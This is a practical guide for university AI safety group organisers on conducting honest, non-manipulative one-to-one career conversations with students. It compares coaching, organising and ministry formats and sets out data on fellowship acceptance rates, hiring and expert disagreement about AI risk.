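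In four experiments that Miller and Rose describe, weighing the pros and cons of a goal made undecided people less committed to it, while people who had already decided became more committed. A student who was leaning towards AI safety might therefore lean less after an even-handed conversation, and the organiser has to be willing to accept that. Miller also concedes that there is "curiously little experimental evidence" that weighing pros and cons in this way, known as a decisional balance, helps people choose or spares them regret. The case for using it with a student therefore rests mainly on fairness.

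### The organising one-to-one

Union and community organisers use one-to-ones to find people who will act with others. In the podcast episode *The Basic Tool of Organizing*, Bretherton interviewed Lina Jamoul, who runs a union of professional state employees in Minnesota. She described a conversation of twenty to thirty minutes in which the organiser tries to learn the other person's "self-interest". Organisers use the term to mean what drives someone, including their hopes for their family and whether they want to act on those hopes. Jamoul also shares something about herself and follows less of a script than she would in a focus group. She isn't trying to sell anything, but the conversation is meant to build power.

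In this tradition the organiser has a purpose for the conversation, but the other person often chooses the issue. Arnie Graf, who spent more than forty years with the Industrial Areas Foundation, a network of community organisations, might start from a parent's complaint about the local school and ask whether she could gather five people to discuss it. An AI safety organiser who borrows this format can't be so flexible, because the group has already chosen its issue. If a student is angry about her rent, the organiser won't help her campaign about it.

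A 2014 guide in the Commons Library, an online collection for campaigners, covers this more direct kind of recruitment and follows the work of the organiser Marshall Ganz. Its sample agenda gives two minutes to the purpose of the meeting, twenty to getting to know each other and ten to a request. The organiser should mention the request when arranging the meeting and again at the start, so that it doesn't surprise the person. The guide calls it a "hard ask", a request that ends in a commitment to a specific action. "Can you come to our team meeting at 6pm at Aleisha's house?" is a good example, because the person can answer yes or no. The guide also advises organisers to convey urgency, present the person as the solution to the problem and never apologise for asking.

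A refusal can mean "not now", "not that" or "not ever". The organiser responds to "not now" by offering another date, to "not that" by offering another task, and to "not ever" by thanking the person and moving on. This is sensible, but polite people often say "I have an exam on Thursday" when they mean "not ever", and the organiser will then invite them again. Someone who gives a second excuse probably means "not ever".

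Organisers also challenge people, which they call agitation. Graf distinguishes this from irritation. If a parent complains about the school and then says she has no time, an irritating organiser accuses her of not really caring. Graf would tell her that she knows her child better than anyone and ask what she would change if she could. When he notices himself becoming self-righteous, he thanks the person and leaves after about twenty minutes, because he thinks anything he does in that mood is useless and could be damaging. Sometimes the person turns up at a meeting two months later.

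These techniques suit small commitments, so an organiser can reasonably make a hard ask about a reading group but not about a student's career. A student who regrets agreeing to a reading group has lost an evening, but she may lose years if she changes her degree because someone made the need sound urgent and called her the solution.

### A campus ministry's appointments

The American Christian ministry Cru also recommends one-on-one meetings with a purpose fixed in advance. Its *How to Have a Personal Appointment with a Student* is for adults who meet high-school students. It tells them to know their purpose, such as sharing their faith or inviting the students to a conference, and to keep it in mind so that they stay on track. It also recommends a casual tone. The adult offers to buy a drink, chats about sport and television, asks a lot of questions and avoids sharing too much too quickly,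 because that can put students on their guard. The first appointment is meant to start a relationship and lead to a second appointment.

In both guides the organiser arrives with a purpose, but the Commons Library tells them to state it in the first two minutes, while Cru asks the adult only to keep it in mind. Their advice on the bill also differs. The Commons Library recommends splitting it, because paying for everything can make the relationship feel transactional.

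Students who agree to meet someone from a ministry like Cru can at least guess that religion will come up. If an AI safety organiser copied Cru's casual opening and invited a student to "chat about your career", she would have no similar clue that AI safety would come up. The organiser would also be copying Cru's measure of success, getting a second appointment, which doesn't measure whether the first one helped her.

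### How much to script

An organiser can use any of these formats with more or less of the wording fixed beforehand.

A memorised pitch gives every student the same claims, lets the committee correct a mistake once for everyone, and gives a nervous beginner something to say. But it leaves little room for the student's own objections. A beginner who has learned only the pitch will get stuck at the first unexpected question, and a student who notices the recitation will wonder how much of the friendliness was rehearsed too.

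A question list standardises the questions and leaves the answers open. It probably suits beginners best, since they can listen instead of thinking up the next question. The Local Career Advice Network supplies wording for the opening, and the guide's author used a call agenda close to GROW at EA Philadelphia. However, the organiser may work down the list regardless of the answers.

Miller and Rollnick give an example from a trial in which therapists followed a manual that required them to draw up a plan for change at the end of a single session, whether or not the client was ready. About two-thirds of the clients became more committed during the session and stayed almost entirely off drugs for the next year. Among the rest, commitment fell to zero just as the planning began, and they went on using drugs often, though about half as often as before. Across a larger set of studies, motivational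 interviewing without a manual had twice the effect of the version with one. Teams without a manual may have had better counsellors, but the trial shows how a fixed last step can do harm. GROW and the organising one-to-one both end with a plan or commitment, and an adviser using them should be prepared to finish without either.

The third option is for the advisee to write the agenda. She might send three questions the day before so the adviser can look up the answers. This builds the most trust, because she can see that the time is hers, but it is also the least consistent format, and a new adviser may get questions they can't answer. It also limits the conversation to what she knew to ask, so the adviser might add one item and label it as their own.

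A weekend course is unlikely to let beginners do without the list. Miller and a colleague gave 22 probation officers a two-day workshop in motivational interviewing. On a seven-point scale where five meant competent, their average score rose from 3.6 to 3.8, and it was 3.9 some months later. The officers thought they had improved markedly and were less interested in learning more, because they believed they had already learned the method. In a later trial with 140 professionals, 29% of those who had only a workshop became newly competent, compared with 60% of those who also had coaching and feedback on recordings. A student organiser who has read a chapter on the method is more likely to learn to favour one side than to learn the skill and restraint that should go with it.

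### The dispute over scripts

Some people in EA dislike scripts because they feel like sales. A student may tell an organiser what makes her angry about the world, then discover that he is following a guide and asks everyone the same question. She may feel foolish for having answered so openly.

Defenders reply that scripts are ordinary in campus groups, and the guides from Cru and the Commons Library support this claim. When organisers argued about this online, one saw nothing wrong with a standardised introductory talk and would have expected a local climate group to use one from its national organisation. But this person had first thought the complaint was about reading a script to someone in a one-on-one, and treated that as a different matter. Another participant replied that EA groups used scripts for small discussions as well as talks.

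The defence works well for talks, because everyone in a lecture hall knows that the speaker prepared. In a private conversation, the student assumes that the organiser is responding to her. A script misleads her only if it depends on that assumption, and an organiser can check this by imagining showing her the script. Almost nobody would mind being told, "These are the questions I usually ask, so tell me which ones you'd like to skip." It would be harder to show her a list of prepared answers to her likely doubts.

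### Matching the format to the invitation

The format should follow from what the organiser said the conversation was for.

| What the invitation offered | Format | Who sets the goal | How it can properly end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with her career plans | Coaching | The student | Next steps towards her goal, which may have nothing to do with AI |
| Help choosing between two paths | Equal attention to both sides | The student | A decision, or more time to think |
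| A chance to hear what the group needs | Organising one-to-one | The organiser | A yes or no to one specific request |

An organiser who badly wants the student to choose AI safety may be unable to give both sides equal attention. It is then better to tell her so and suggest that she also talk to someone with no stake in her choice. The table omits the one-sided questioning used in motivational interviewing because the organiser's group would gain from the change it encourages.

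Mixing formats causes trouble. Suppose the organiser offers the student help with career plans and begins as a coach, asking what would be useful and what is holding her back. She says she wants work that matters and worries that she isn't clever enough. Twenty-five minutes in, the organiser says, "You told me you want your work to matter. We need people like you on our reading course. Can you start on Thursday?"

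A coach could have asked those opening questions, and a community organiser could have made that request, but combining the two misleads her. She spoke openly because she thought her answers would help with her own plans. Had she known a request was coming, she might have kept her worries to herself, as people do with recruiters. Now she has to refuse someone who has just quoted her hopes back to her. She may say yes just to end the conversation and then not turn up on Thursday, so the organiser gains little either.

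The organiser can still change format if they tell her they are doing so. After answering her internship question, they might say, "That's the careers part done. I'd also like to ask you about our reading course, and it's fine to say no." A request sent by message the next day would be even easier to refuse.

A committee can check whether it is mixing formats by counting how many career chats end with an invitation to the group's own course. If nearly all do, the students are probably not setting the goal, regardless of what the organiser asks at the start.

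## Holding the conversation, from first question to next steps

Suppose the student from the fair accepts the candid invitation and has 45 minutes before a lecture. She has three ideas about what to do. A trading firm has offered her a summer internship and wants an answer by Friday of next week. A lecturer thinks she should consider a doctorate in machine learning, the branch of computing behind current AI. She would also like to do something about climate change, because her home town floods most winters.

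They could divide the time like this:

| Minutes | Step | What the organiser should know by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Time and goal | What she wants to leave with |
| 5–12 | Situation | What she will do if nobody advises her |
| 12–18 | Motives and constraints | What she won't give up |
| 18–28 | Problems worth working on | Which problems matter to her, and why |
| 28–36 | Options | Which choice is urgent, and what could rule each one out |
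| 36–42 | Next steps | What she will do, and by when |
| 42–45 | Recap | How she describes her options herself |

Professional advisers discuss the same topics but don't agree on where to start. In Hutchinson, Wiblin and colleagues (2020), *Michelle Hutchinson on what people most often ask 80,000 Hours*, the organisation's then head of advising describes beginning with the world's most pressing problems and what the person wants to achieve. She then goes through the options, tries to rank them, looks for the main uncertainties and ends with next steps. A later outline from 80,000 Hours begins with the advisee's situation and default path, then turns to what the world needs, setting aside the advisee's skills. The later order suits student organisers better, because they have no application form from which to learn about things like upcoming deadlines.

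### Before the conversation

80,000 Hours sends each advisee a document that asks how they define positive impact, which areas they want to work on and which careers appeal to them. Advisees often call it one of the most valuable parts of the service, although it amounts to an hour of writing on their own. Hutchinson's team also considered asking people for a "Plan Z", what they could do if everything else went wrong, such as living with their parents and working in the local library. Hutchinson didn't expect to discuss it on the call, but thought everyone should have one.

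A student organiser can send three questions by message: what are you choosing between, when do you have to decide, and what would you most like to find out? If the answers mention a trading firm's deadline, the organiser can ask an older student whether such firms give extensions.

In *Guide to Successful 1-1s*, Thomas (2018) tells new organisers to over-prepare for their first five or so conversations and to think afterwards about how each could have gone better. Porteous describes a typical day for experienced advisers as about an hour of preparation for three hours of calls, or about fifteen minutes of preparation for a 45-minute conversation.

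### Agreeing the time and the goal

The organiser first checks how long the student has, then asks what she most hopes to get from the conversation. *How to have high impact conversations*, a page of tips for people whom 80,000 Hours introduces to its advisees, suggests this question and says that its own advisers usually ask it. The student wants to know whether the internship would close off the other two paths. That is much narrower than "career advice", and at the end they can both tell whether she got an answer.

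Next, the organiser asks permission to discuss a subject the advisee didn't come for. In a 2022 podcast from 80,000 Hours, the adviser Habiba Islam said she asks at the start of a call whether she may spend a little while discussing which problems matter before giving concrete careers advice. At that point the advisee can still negotiate how the time is used.

Thomas suggests a similar question, but his wording makes it harder to refuse. In his version, the organiser says there is good evidence that cause prioritisation is the most important thing to think about for impact, adds that some people find it personal, and asks, "are you keen to chat about it?" A student who says no is declining to discuss what the organiser has just called most important. It would be fairer to say, "I'd like ten minutes on which problems are worth working on. Would that help, or do you need the time for the internship?"

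### Her situation, motives and constraints

Thomas's list opens with easy questions. "What degree are you doing?" mostly helps the student relax. "How did you find out about EA?", which an AI safety group would adapt, shows how much the student has already heard and from whom. "Have you been to any of our events before?" is partly a recruiting question, since Thomas notes that it leads naturally into telling the student about events. "Is there anything that you're stuck on that I can help you with?" is more useful to the student, because the answer shows whether she lacks information or confidence, or just can't decide.

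An adviser at 80,000 Hours who has spoken to about 1,400 people has published a longer list of questions. The best one for this stage is "What is your default plan?", because the answer is what the student would do without the conversation. She would accept the internship, hope it leads to a job offer and think about everything else later. The list also includes questions about how soon she needs to move, where she has applied and what is blocking her. If she has applied to eleven trading firms and no climate organisations, the organiser should ask whether that reflects what she wants or only which employers visit the campus.

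Rob Wiblin, who used to advise for 80,000 Hours, recalled in the interview with Hutchinson that gathering these facts took up much of a call, and that he could still easily miss something important. Alex Lawsen, who managed the advisers until 2023, trained them to fill the gaps early, check their understanding with the advisee and move on as soon as they knew enough. He described this in Hoskin's *We're the 80,000 Hours Career Advising team*, a Q&A held shortly after he left. To check their understanding, the organiser might say, "So the internship is the only thing with a deadline, and the other two are still ideas. Is that right?"

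On motives and constraints, the experienced adviser's list covers money, location, the tasks the student likes, whether she wants to manage people, and how important impact is compared with her other preferences. A student can claim that everything matters, so the most revealing question is which preference she would relax first to get an otherwise perfect job. This student would move to another city and, after graduating, accept lower pay. But she owes rent through August and has to earn money this summer, so the organiser can rule out the unpaid AI safety project they had meant to suggest.

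EA Israel's *Guide for conducting career consultation* treats motives other than altruism as legitimate. It argues that acknowledging them lets people talk candidly about the whole decision, which makes them more likely to act on it. Some advisees hide motives such as needing to pay the rent because they think the adviser wants to hear something nobler. Lawsen thought advisers could usually spot this and reassure the person. An organiser on their fourth conversation probably can't, so they should raise the subject themselves, for example by saying "Most people I talk to need the money. Do you?"

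Another adviser in the same session often meets people who can give a reason for what they want to do but can't explain the reason behind it. Asking "why?" twice is a good way to find out whether someone has a goal or just a next step. But the organiser should be careful about what they say next, because a student who has just realised she can't say what her career is for will be unusually receptive to someone who offers her an answer.

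### How the organiser brings up AI

Eighteen minutes in, the student has mentioned climate change twice and AI only as a technology. The organiser can raise AI risk in several ways. Some that the guides recommend can inform or steer the student, depending on how the organiser uses them.

The most common question is which problem the student thinks is most pressing. Thomas prefers this to asking whether she has thought about cause prioritisation, because she could answer "yes" to that without thinking. If she works out her own answer, she also has less need to rely on the organiser's. The question can also give people confidence. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Michelle Hutchinson recalled advising a woman with a Cambridge doctorate in physics who felt she wasn't clever enough to have a view on such things.

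The experienced adviser's list includes further questions for finding out what her answer depends on: whether future people matter, how she feels about a certain benefit compared with a larger but uncertain one, and "Do you buy this x-risk stuff?" ("x-risk" means existential risk). If she cares mostly about people alive today, an argument about the far future won't move her, but one about AI harming people in her lifetime might. If she wants to be sure of making a difference, she may dislike speculative research on any subject, including climate. The casual wording of the last question helps by making it easy to say no.

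The same questions steer the person answering when the organiser is grading her answers. Thomas uses the question about the most pressing problem to find out how "sophisticated" someone's thinking about causes is. An organiser who believes that sophisticated people end up at AI will take the answer "climate change" as a sign that she needs help. They can check for this by asking themselves what they would have done if she had said "AI". If they would have nodded and moved on, they are questioning her because of her conclusion.

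It also matters whether the organiser asks before suggesting anything. 80,000 Hours advertises its AI career adviser with a sample conversation in which a biology graduate wants to do research that matters. The program first suggests biosecurity. It asks which problems the graduate thinks are most important only after the graduate asks whether biosecurity is the only option, and by then the suggestion may have affected the answer.

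Thomas also recommends following up with two readings, one on the cause that interests the student and another on "a different, potentially higher impact area". The organiser explains in the message that the group likes people to explore and challenge their beliefs. The student can then read an argument privately, in her own time, and stop whenever she likes.

But the challenge tends to reach only students who favour other causes, because an organiser who thinks AI is the most important problem has no higher-impact area to suggest to a student who already agrees. The choice of articles can be uneven too. Thomas's 2018 list of common resources had several pieces on existential risk and the long-run future but none on climate change, so an organiser in a hurry would have paired a carefully chosen article on existential risk with whatever a search turned up on climate. To make the pair informative,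 the organiser can ask someone who works on climate for the best introduction, say which article they find more convincing, and add a good criticism of AI safety, which students who say "AI" should also get.

The riskiest advice comes from Thomas, who describes a one-on-one as a way to reduce "friction" on someone's path to becoming more engaged in EA. He writes that some people get stuck because they haven't engaged with the arguments for longtermism, and "you are the grease that reduces that friction" by sending articles and discussing them. Others get stuck because they don't think cause prioritisation is very important, so the organiser gives reasons why it could be.

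The word "friction" suits practical obstacles but not doubts. If the student wanted to try AI safety research but didn't know that paid fellowships existed, telling her would save her a month. If she has heard the argument for working on AI and thinks it rests on guesses, she isn't stuck, and she may be right. Organisers need to follow the advice Thomas gives elsewhere in the guide and find out which arguments a person has and hasn't engaged with. An organiser can offer the student an argument she hasn't heard, but once she has considered it and disagreed, more articles would only wear her down. The organiser could also ask themselves whether they would help just as readily with an application to a climate charity.

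Consider how two organisers might respond when the student says, "Climate change, probably. My town floods most winters."

The first says, "That's great, so you care about future generations. Have you thought about AI? It could wipe everyone out, and far fewer people work on it than on climate."

The second asks what she would most like to change about the floods, and listens. Then they say, "My answer is AI, partly because far fewer people work on it. I can give you the case in two minutes, including where critics think it's weak, or we can stay with climate."

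Both organisers brought up AI and mentioned that fewer people work on it. But the first attributed a belief to the student that she hadn't expressed. She talked about floods that happen now, and the organiser turned this into concern for future generations because that leads more easily to the topic of extinction. Hutchinson has found that some advisees do care about climate change because of its long-run effects, even though they began by saying that they would rather help people in the present. This can be useful for an advisee to discover, but she discovers it only if the adviser asks. Even a student who does care about the far future would need further reasons to think that AI threatens it more than climate change does, and that she could help. The second organiser tells the student whose opinion she is hearing and gives her a way to decline.

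Striking facts need similar care. Islam sometimes points out that the United States spends a tenth as much on climate change as on welfare, and a tenth of that on preventing pandemics. This helps people see how unevenly money is spread, but it doesn't show where one more computing graduate would do the most good. She also used to surprise people with a forecast that put the median date for transformative AI at 2050. Three years later, some student organisers were planning around 2027. An organiser who quotes a forecast should give its date and author so that the student can check whether it is out of date.

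### When the advisee isn't drawn to AI

The second organiser gives the two-minute case, and the student says it's interesting but she would still rather work on climate. In the 2023 session, advisers at 80,000 Hours wrote that if AI risk doesn't excite someone, or the person doesn't seem a good fit, they discuss what that person is interested in instead. They didn't think people could keep working for years on something that didn't interest them much. Some of the team had considered careers in AI safety themselves and decided against them. One adviser also said they don't usually push someone to switch if that person feels good about their role and is making progress.

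They acknowledged that they are more likely to point people towards causes such as AI safety than away from them, partly because they know those fields best. But they seem relaxed when advisees choose something unexpected. Islam checked in with one advisee a few months after a call and found that the person had taken up something like finding their bliss through meditation. She thought, "Good for you. Have fun."

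Hutchinson, speaking a few years earlier, described pushing people harder. Vaidehi's *Excerpts from Michelle Hutchinsons' 80K Podcast on Advising*, an edited version of the 2020 interview for people who give career advice, quotes her saying she has to "push somewhat hard" with people who are sceptical or have a fixed track in mind. One man was considering sustainability consulting, but took a different job that she thought would do much more good. He emailed her that her advice was the medicine he hadn't wanted but needed. Others came expecting help with their own cause, but she pressed the case for something perhaps a hundred times more impactful, and they ended up disillusioned with 80,000 Hours. She found it very difficult to know where to draw the line between being frank and being kind.

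The grateful man is weak evidence for pushing, because people put off by an adviser are less likely to write and say so. In EA Israel's experience, consultations that felt confrontational to the advisee were also ineffective, although its *Guide* accepts that some challenge to someone's views can help. All of this evidence comes from advisers describing their own work. The 80,000 Hours team had no good statistics on how people's interests changed between applying, talking and choosing a job, so an outsider can't tell how often its advisers drop the subject and how often they push. A student organiser will hear "no" more often than those advisers do, because 80,000 Hours selects applicants partly for their interest in its top problems.

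Hutchinson thought very polite advisees were the hardest to read. They went along happily with a long discussion of causes, then wrote in their feedback that moving on sooner would have been more useful. If someone with her experience can miss this, an organiser shouldn't rely on the student's expression. They can watch the clock and say, "That's ten minutes on causes. Shall we carry on, or get to the internship?"

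Asking "What would make you change your mind about that?", a question from the experienced adviser's list, helps the organiser tell a passing doubt from a settled preference. If the student says, "I'd need to see what someone like me could do about AI," the organiser can give her that information. If she says, "Nothing, really, I want to work on flooding," the organiser can believe her. The organiser should also be ready to say what would change their own mind about AI.

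### Comparing the options

The student came in with three options and thinks she has to choose one. When the organiser writes them down, they turn out to barely compete. The internship lasts ten weeks, and she has to decide by Friday week. A doctorate would take several years and couldn't begin until she has her degree. Climate change is a problem she could work on as an engineer, a civil servant or a researcher with a doctorate in machine learning. The outline from 80,000 Hours separates long-run paths from immediate decisions for this sort of reason. She asked whether the internship would close off the other two options, and one summer probably won't.

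It could still do so indirectly. Hutchinson warns that some consulting firms try to be the first to make an offer, and that people with a safe offer find it harder to keep applying elsewhere. A job offer from a trading firm at the end of the summer could have the same effect. The student might decide now to apply for two climate jobs next autumn, whether or not the firm offers her a job.

Advisers usually try to add options before removing any. With a timer set for five minutes, the student can list every job she can think of that involves computing and floods. Hutchinson finds that this disappoints some advisees, who had hoped to leave with fewer choices. She then tries to finish with a ranked list in which the top two or three options are clear, along with a low-effort way to test each one.

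Advisers disagree about how to rank the options. Hutchinson thinks people tend to list jobs that do some good and then pick the most appealing. She wants them to rank by impact first and then go down the list until they find something that suits them, because the best options may be hundreds of times better than the others. But in the 2023 session, advisers from her own team wrote that differences in personal fit are often larger than differences between problems. If so, a student who starts from the problem may rule out the job she would have been best at. Neither Hutchinson nor the other advisers gave data for these claims. The organiser can ask the student to rank the options once by impact and once by personal fit, and then discuss the ones that moved most.

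She may also be ranking jobs without knowing what the work involves. Hutchinson spoke to a strong mathematician who planned to study economics for research on global priorities. Discussing the work made it clear that he loved pure maths and that economics wouldn't give him much of it. AI safety research seemed better to try first. Other people rule out quantitative trading because they imagine confident men shouting at each other, but some funds employ many quiet mathematicians. The experienced adviser's list includes a question that is useful for discussing the doctorate, the Hamming question, named after the mathematician Richard Hamming: what are the most important problems in your field, and why aren't you working on them? If the student can't name a problem in machine learning that she would like to solve, she may be considering the doctorate mainly because her lecturer suggested it.

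An organiser can also bias the comparison by accident. Hutchinson found it easier to help people move into global priorities research, her old field, because she knew the roles and the people in it. An AI safety organiser will likewise have names, dates and links for AI safety, but only a vague suggestion, such as looking at some charities, for another option. The student will prefer the option that sounds more concrete. If the organiser lists few climate jobs because they know nothing about the field, they should say so.

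Suppose the student now says, "I don't think I'm good enough for a doctorate, and the trading money would be nice."

A steering organiser replies, "Honestly, you'd be brilliant. It would be such a waste to go into trading when a doctorate could take you straight into AI safety."

Another organiser asks, "What makes you think you're not good enough?" She says she got a middling mark in statistics and has never done any research. The organiser tells her they can't judge whether she's good enough, but a doctoral student or her project supervisor could. They add that a doctorate could lead to AI safety or climate modelling, or back to trading, and that a summer's pay would cover the rent she mentioned.

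The first organiser has no basis for the compliment and considers only the benefit of a doctorate that they themselves care about. They also treat her need for money as a temptation, though she had explained it twenty minutes earlier. The second organiser treats her doubt as a question that somebody could answer.

Some advisees still need encouragement. Hutchinson says quite a few won't apply for competitive jobs because they assume they would fail. Wiblin pointed out that an overconfident applicant wastes only a bit of time, while an underconfident one may miss a much better career by not spending a few more weeks on applications. This is a good argument for sending off an application, which takes little time, but a weaker one for starting a doctorate. 80,000 Hours tests its AI adviser with invented users who correctly suspect that a job is too much of a stretch for them, to make sure it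 doesn't give them meaningless encouragement. A committee could use the same test when it trains new organisers. This part of the conversation should also cover the chances of finding work in AI safety, in more than a sentence.

### Next steps

The 80,000 Hours outline ends with questions about what the advisee should do in the next week, month, six months and year, and she writes down when she will do it. For a second-year student, the next week and month are probably enough. The experienced adviser's list adds a helpful prompt: is there anyone you can ask about that, or someone you could email out of the blue?

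Small suggestions can matter a great deal. Islam recommended several people to a policy organisation that was hiring for an operations role. One of them had already seen the advertisement and decided she wasn't qualified. When the hiring manager wrote that 80,000 Hours thought she would be a good fit, she applied and got the job. The nudge worked well because it corrected her mistake about her abilities and asked her only to apply. It would be about as likely to persuade someone who had been right to think she was unqualified, so organisers should save it for steps that are easy to undo.

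With six minutes left, the student asks, "So what should I do now?"

An organiser who steers the conversation has the answer ready: "Read this article on AI risk, email my friend about her alignment project and come to our workshop on Saturday. I'll message you on Sunday to see how you got on."

The other organiser asks what she needs to know before Friday week, and who could tell her. She decides to ask the firm for another fortnight, ask last year's interns how many of them kept applying for other jobs, and ask her lecturer to introduce her to a doctoral student. The organiser then says, "I'd add an article on AI safety to the list, but leave it off if you'd rather."

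In the steered version, every step leads towards the group and none helps with the deadline. The organiser has also promised to check on tasks the student never chose. An organiser can test a plan by crossing out everything that would be useless to the student if she never worked on AI. This would leave nothing in the steered plan and remove only one article from the other.

### How to end

It is better to end by asking the student to sum up than for the organiser to do it, as many do. An organiser's summary is quick and accurate, but it shows only that the organiser was listening. The organiser could ask, "If a friend asked you tonight what your options are, what would you tell them?" The student might say, "I can do the internship without giving up on climate, and I need to find out whether I'd like research." If she instead repeats the organiser's own phrases, saying that AI safety is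 the most neglected problem and she should probably aim for a technical role, then either she has been convinced or she is being polite. The organiser can then ask what she finds least convincing about that view, since someone who has thought it over will usually have an answer.

She also needs to be able to say no, and telling her "no pressure" isn't enough. The organiser can ask a question that she can answer either way, such as "Do you want to hear any more about AI safety after today?", and treat her the same whatever she answers. If she says no, the organiser still sends her the trading firm contact they promised. It helps to tell her this beforehand, because otherwise she can't know that the help doesn't depend on her answer.

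Finally, the organiser should refer her to someone who disagrees with them. In the 2023 session, an 80,000 Hours adviser wrote that giving good advice is really hard and that people should seek it from many sources. Porteous expects his advisers to tell people when they think colleagues would disagree with their advice. A student organiser can do this too, by saying, for example, "Most of our committee would tell you to skip the trading job. I'm less sure." But the committee members probably all agree about AI, so the student also needs the name of someone outside the group.

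For her, that could be a climate researcher who thinks worries about AI are overblown, or a doctoral student who left machine learning. The organiser should choose someone who will argue well, and introduce them without warning her about what that person gets wrong. An organiser who can't think of anyone could start with the university's climate scientists, who hold office hours.

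## Telling the advisee what the adviser knows

Suppose the student reads the article on AI safety and comes back three weeks later, alarmed, asking whether she should leave her degree and apply for research programmes full time. The organiser has discussed AI risk dozens of times, but the student has only just started thinking about it.

### What each of them knows

The information gap is the difference between what the adviser and the advisee know about the purpose of the conversation, the arguments and the job market. An adviser who has heard the case for AI risk many times knows which objections are strong and which have good replies. The advisee hears the case and the objections all at once. If she can't answer an argument within a minute, she may take that as a sign that it is right. The adviser can help by telling her which objection they find hardest to answer, and that she doesn't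 need an opinion by the end of the month.

Organisers also forget how the case sounds the first time. Lucy and Josh, who founded an AI safety group at the University of British Columbia, anonymously surveyed participants at the first and last sessions of their introductory course, asking whether they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The answers hardly changed. Josh had come in believing that AI had a double-digit percentage chance of causing extinction within a decade, and he was confused that participants didn't see it that way. Only 22 people answered the first survey and 16 the last, so the group could have missed a modest effect. But an organiser who finds the conclusion obvious is probably a poor judge of what a newcomer still needs to hear.

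The student knows things the organiser doesn't, such as whether her parents rely on her wages, whether she is coping with this term, and whether she wants to leave because of AI or because she dreads her statistics exam. She may not want to discuss any of this with another student. The organiser can still give conditional advice, such as "If you couldn't manage four months without pay, I wouldn't leave", and the student can check the condition in private.

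### Places on training programmes

Beginners often enter AI safety research through a fellowship, a short programme that pairs each newcomer with a mentor. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 leaders of AI safety organisations suggested ways to build skills. BlueDot's courses came first, followed by several fellowships, including MATS.

MATS, one of the best-known programmes, publishes unusually detailed figures. In summer 2026, 2,203 people applied and 126 (5.7%) got offers, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. Only 804 got as far as applying to individual mentors. Of those who chose empirical research, 6.4% got an offer, compared with 3.8% for policy and strategy, though applicants could choose several subjects. An organiser should know this before suggesting policy as an easier way in to a student with weak maths.

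Some other programmes are harder to enter, and some are easier. Pivotal, which runs a nine-week fellowship in London, put its acceptance rate at around 3% in 2026 and the rate at similar programmes at 1–5%. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025) reports that SPAR, a part-time programme that Kairos runs, took about 18% of applicants in one recent round.

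Older advice about these programmes may be too optimistic. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, in the online publication Transformer, reported a roughly twentyfold rise in applications to MATS over three years. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives 1,184 completed applications for its sixth round and 2,210 for its tenth, slightly less than double. Unless the two counts use different definitions, most of the twentyfold rise came before the sixth round. Either way, a graduate who got into MATS in its first years may badly overestimate a student's chances today.

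Applying also takes time. yeedrag spent 22 hours on one application to MATS, including 13 on sections for particular mentors and three on a work test, and didn't get in. Pivotal's main form should take most people less than an hour, plus 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor.

### The first paid job

AI safety employers mostly need people who can work without much supervision, though the student will often hear simply that the field badly needs people. John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS in late 2025, and found that the field was short of senior researchers who could supervise juniors. An organisation with money and unfilled posts can still turn a beginner away because nobody is free to train them. Teichman also found that employers relied most on having worked with a candidate or hearing from a trusted colleague who had, which helps explain why fellowships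 matter so much.

The advertised vacancies fit this account. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June. About 6% of them, or roughly four jobs, were open to people early in their careers, and 46% had an explicitly senior title. The count excludes jobs at frontier AI companies, which build the most capable systems, and jobs that employers filled through their own contacts.

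Experience doesn't guarantee a quick move into AI safety. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 professionals trying to enter the field and seven people on the hiring side. One employer had received 670 applications for a single post. One candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. At least three candidates had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families. Candidates at every stage often got little or no explanation for a rejection, so they couldn't tell whether to improve, wait or give up. In *From comfort zone to frontiers of impact*, another job seeker counted 51 applications and 50 rejections between the start of 2024 and April 2025.

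A student probably needs years to get into AI safety work. In Yixiong and Parv's *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* (2025), the organisers of Georgia Tech's group estimate that a good first-year student needs at least two years to become technically skilled enough for industry. A University of Chicago organiser replied that a very junior student probably needs three years or more to reach an organisation that does good research, even if an early research project saves about a year. Both figures are estimates, and nobody in the exchange had tracked a whole year group.

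MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in the field. This is encouraging for someone with an offer, but it covers only people MATS had already selected. An organiser who quotes it should also give the 5.7% figure.

### Funders, visas and living costs

Much of the non-profit side of the field depends on a few donors. Transformer describes MATS and similar programmes as relying on a tight circle of funders with ties to EA, and reports that Coefficient Giving alone had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. If Coefficient Giving changed its priorities, a student's fellowship, the organisations she hoped to join and the group that advised her could all have less money at once. Jobs at AI companies don't carry this risk, but they are disputed for other reasons.

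Money and visas can rule out a programme regardless of talent. MATS currently offers a $19,200 stipend, provides free housing and travel, and covers the cost of a J-1 visa, a temporary US visa for exchange visitors. Many part-time programmes pay nothing. Some employers hold work tests in person over several days, which is difficult for candidates who need a visa or can't take time off. Students abroad have a more urgent problem, because their right to stay usually depends on their enrolment.

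### What she keeps if it fails

Porteous advises people to consider working as a software or machine learning engineer before moving into safety, because it improves their chances and gives them "a very solid plan B". He adds that many safety roles are hard to get even with experience. Engineering is a less solid fallback for someone who hasn't started yet. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry, reports that new graduates and interns are having a harder time getting hired.

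Programming, statistics, clear writing and a finished research project would help the student in other jobs much more than knowing the vocabulary of AI safety or which organisations have fallen out with each other. Before she commits a summer, the organiser can ask her what she would show an employer who had never heard of AI safety. A degree would be the most widely recognised answer, and if she left two-thirds of the way through, she would lose far more than a third of its value.

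### What informed people dispute

The student also needs to know that experts disagree about the premises of the advice. Estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe run from almost zero, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. Of these, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. An organiser who quotes only the 77% makes it sound as if most experts expect a disaster.

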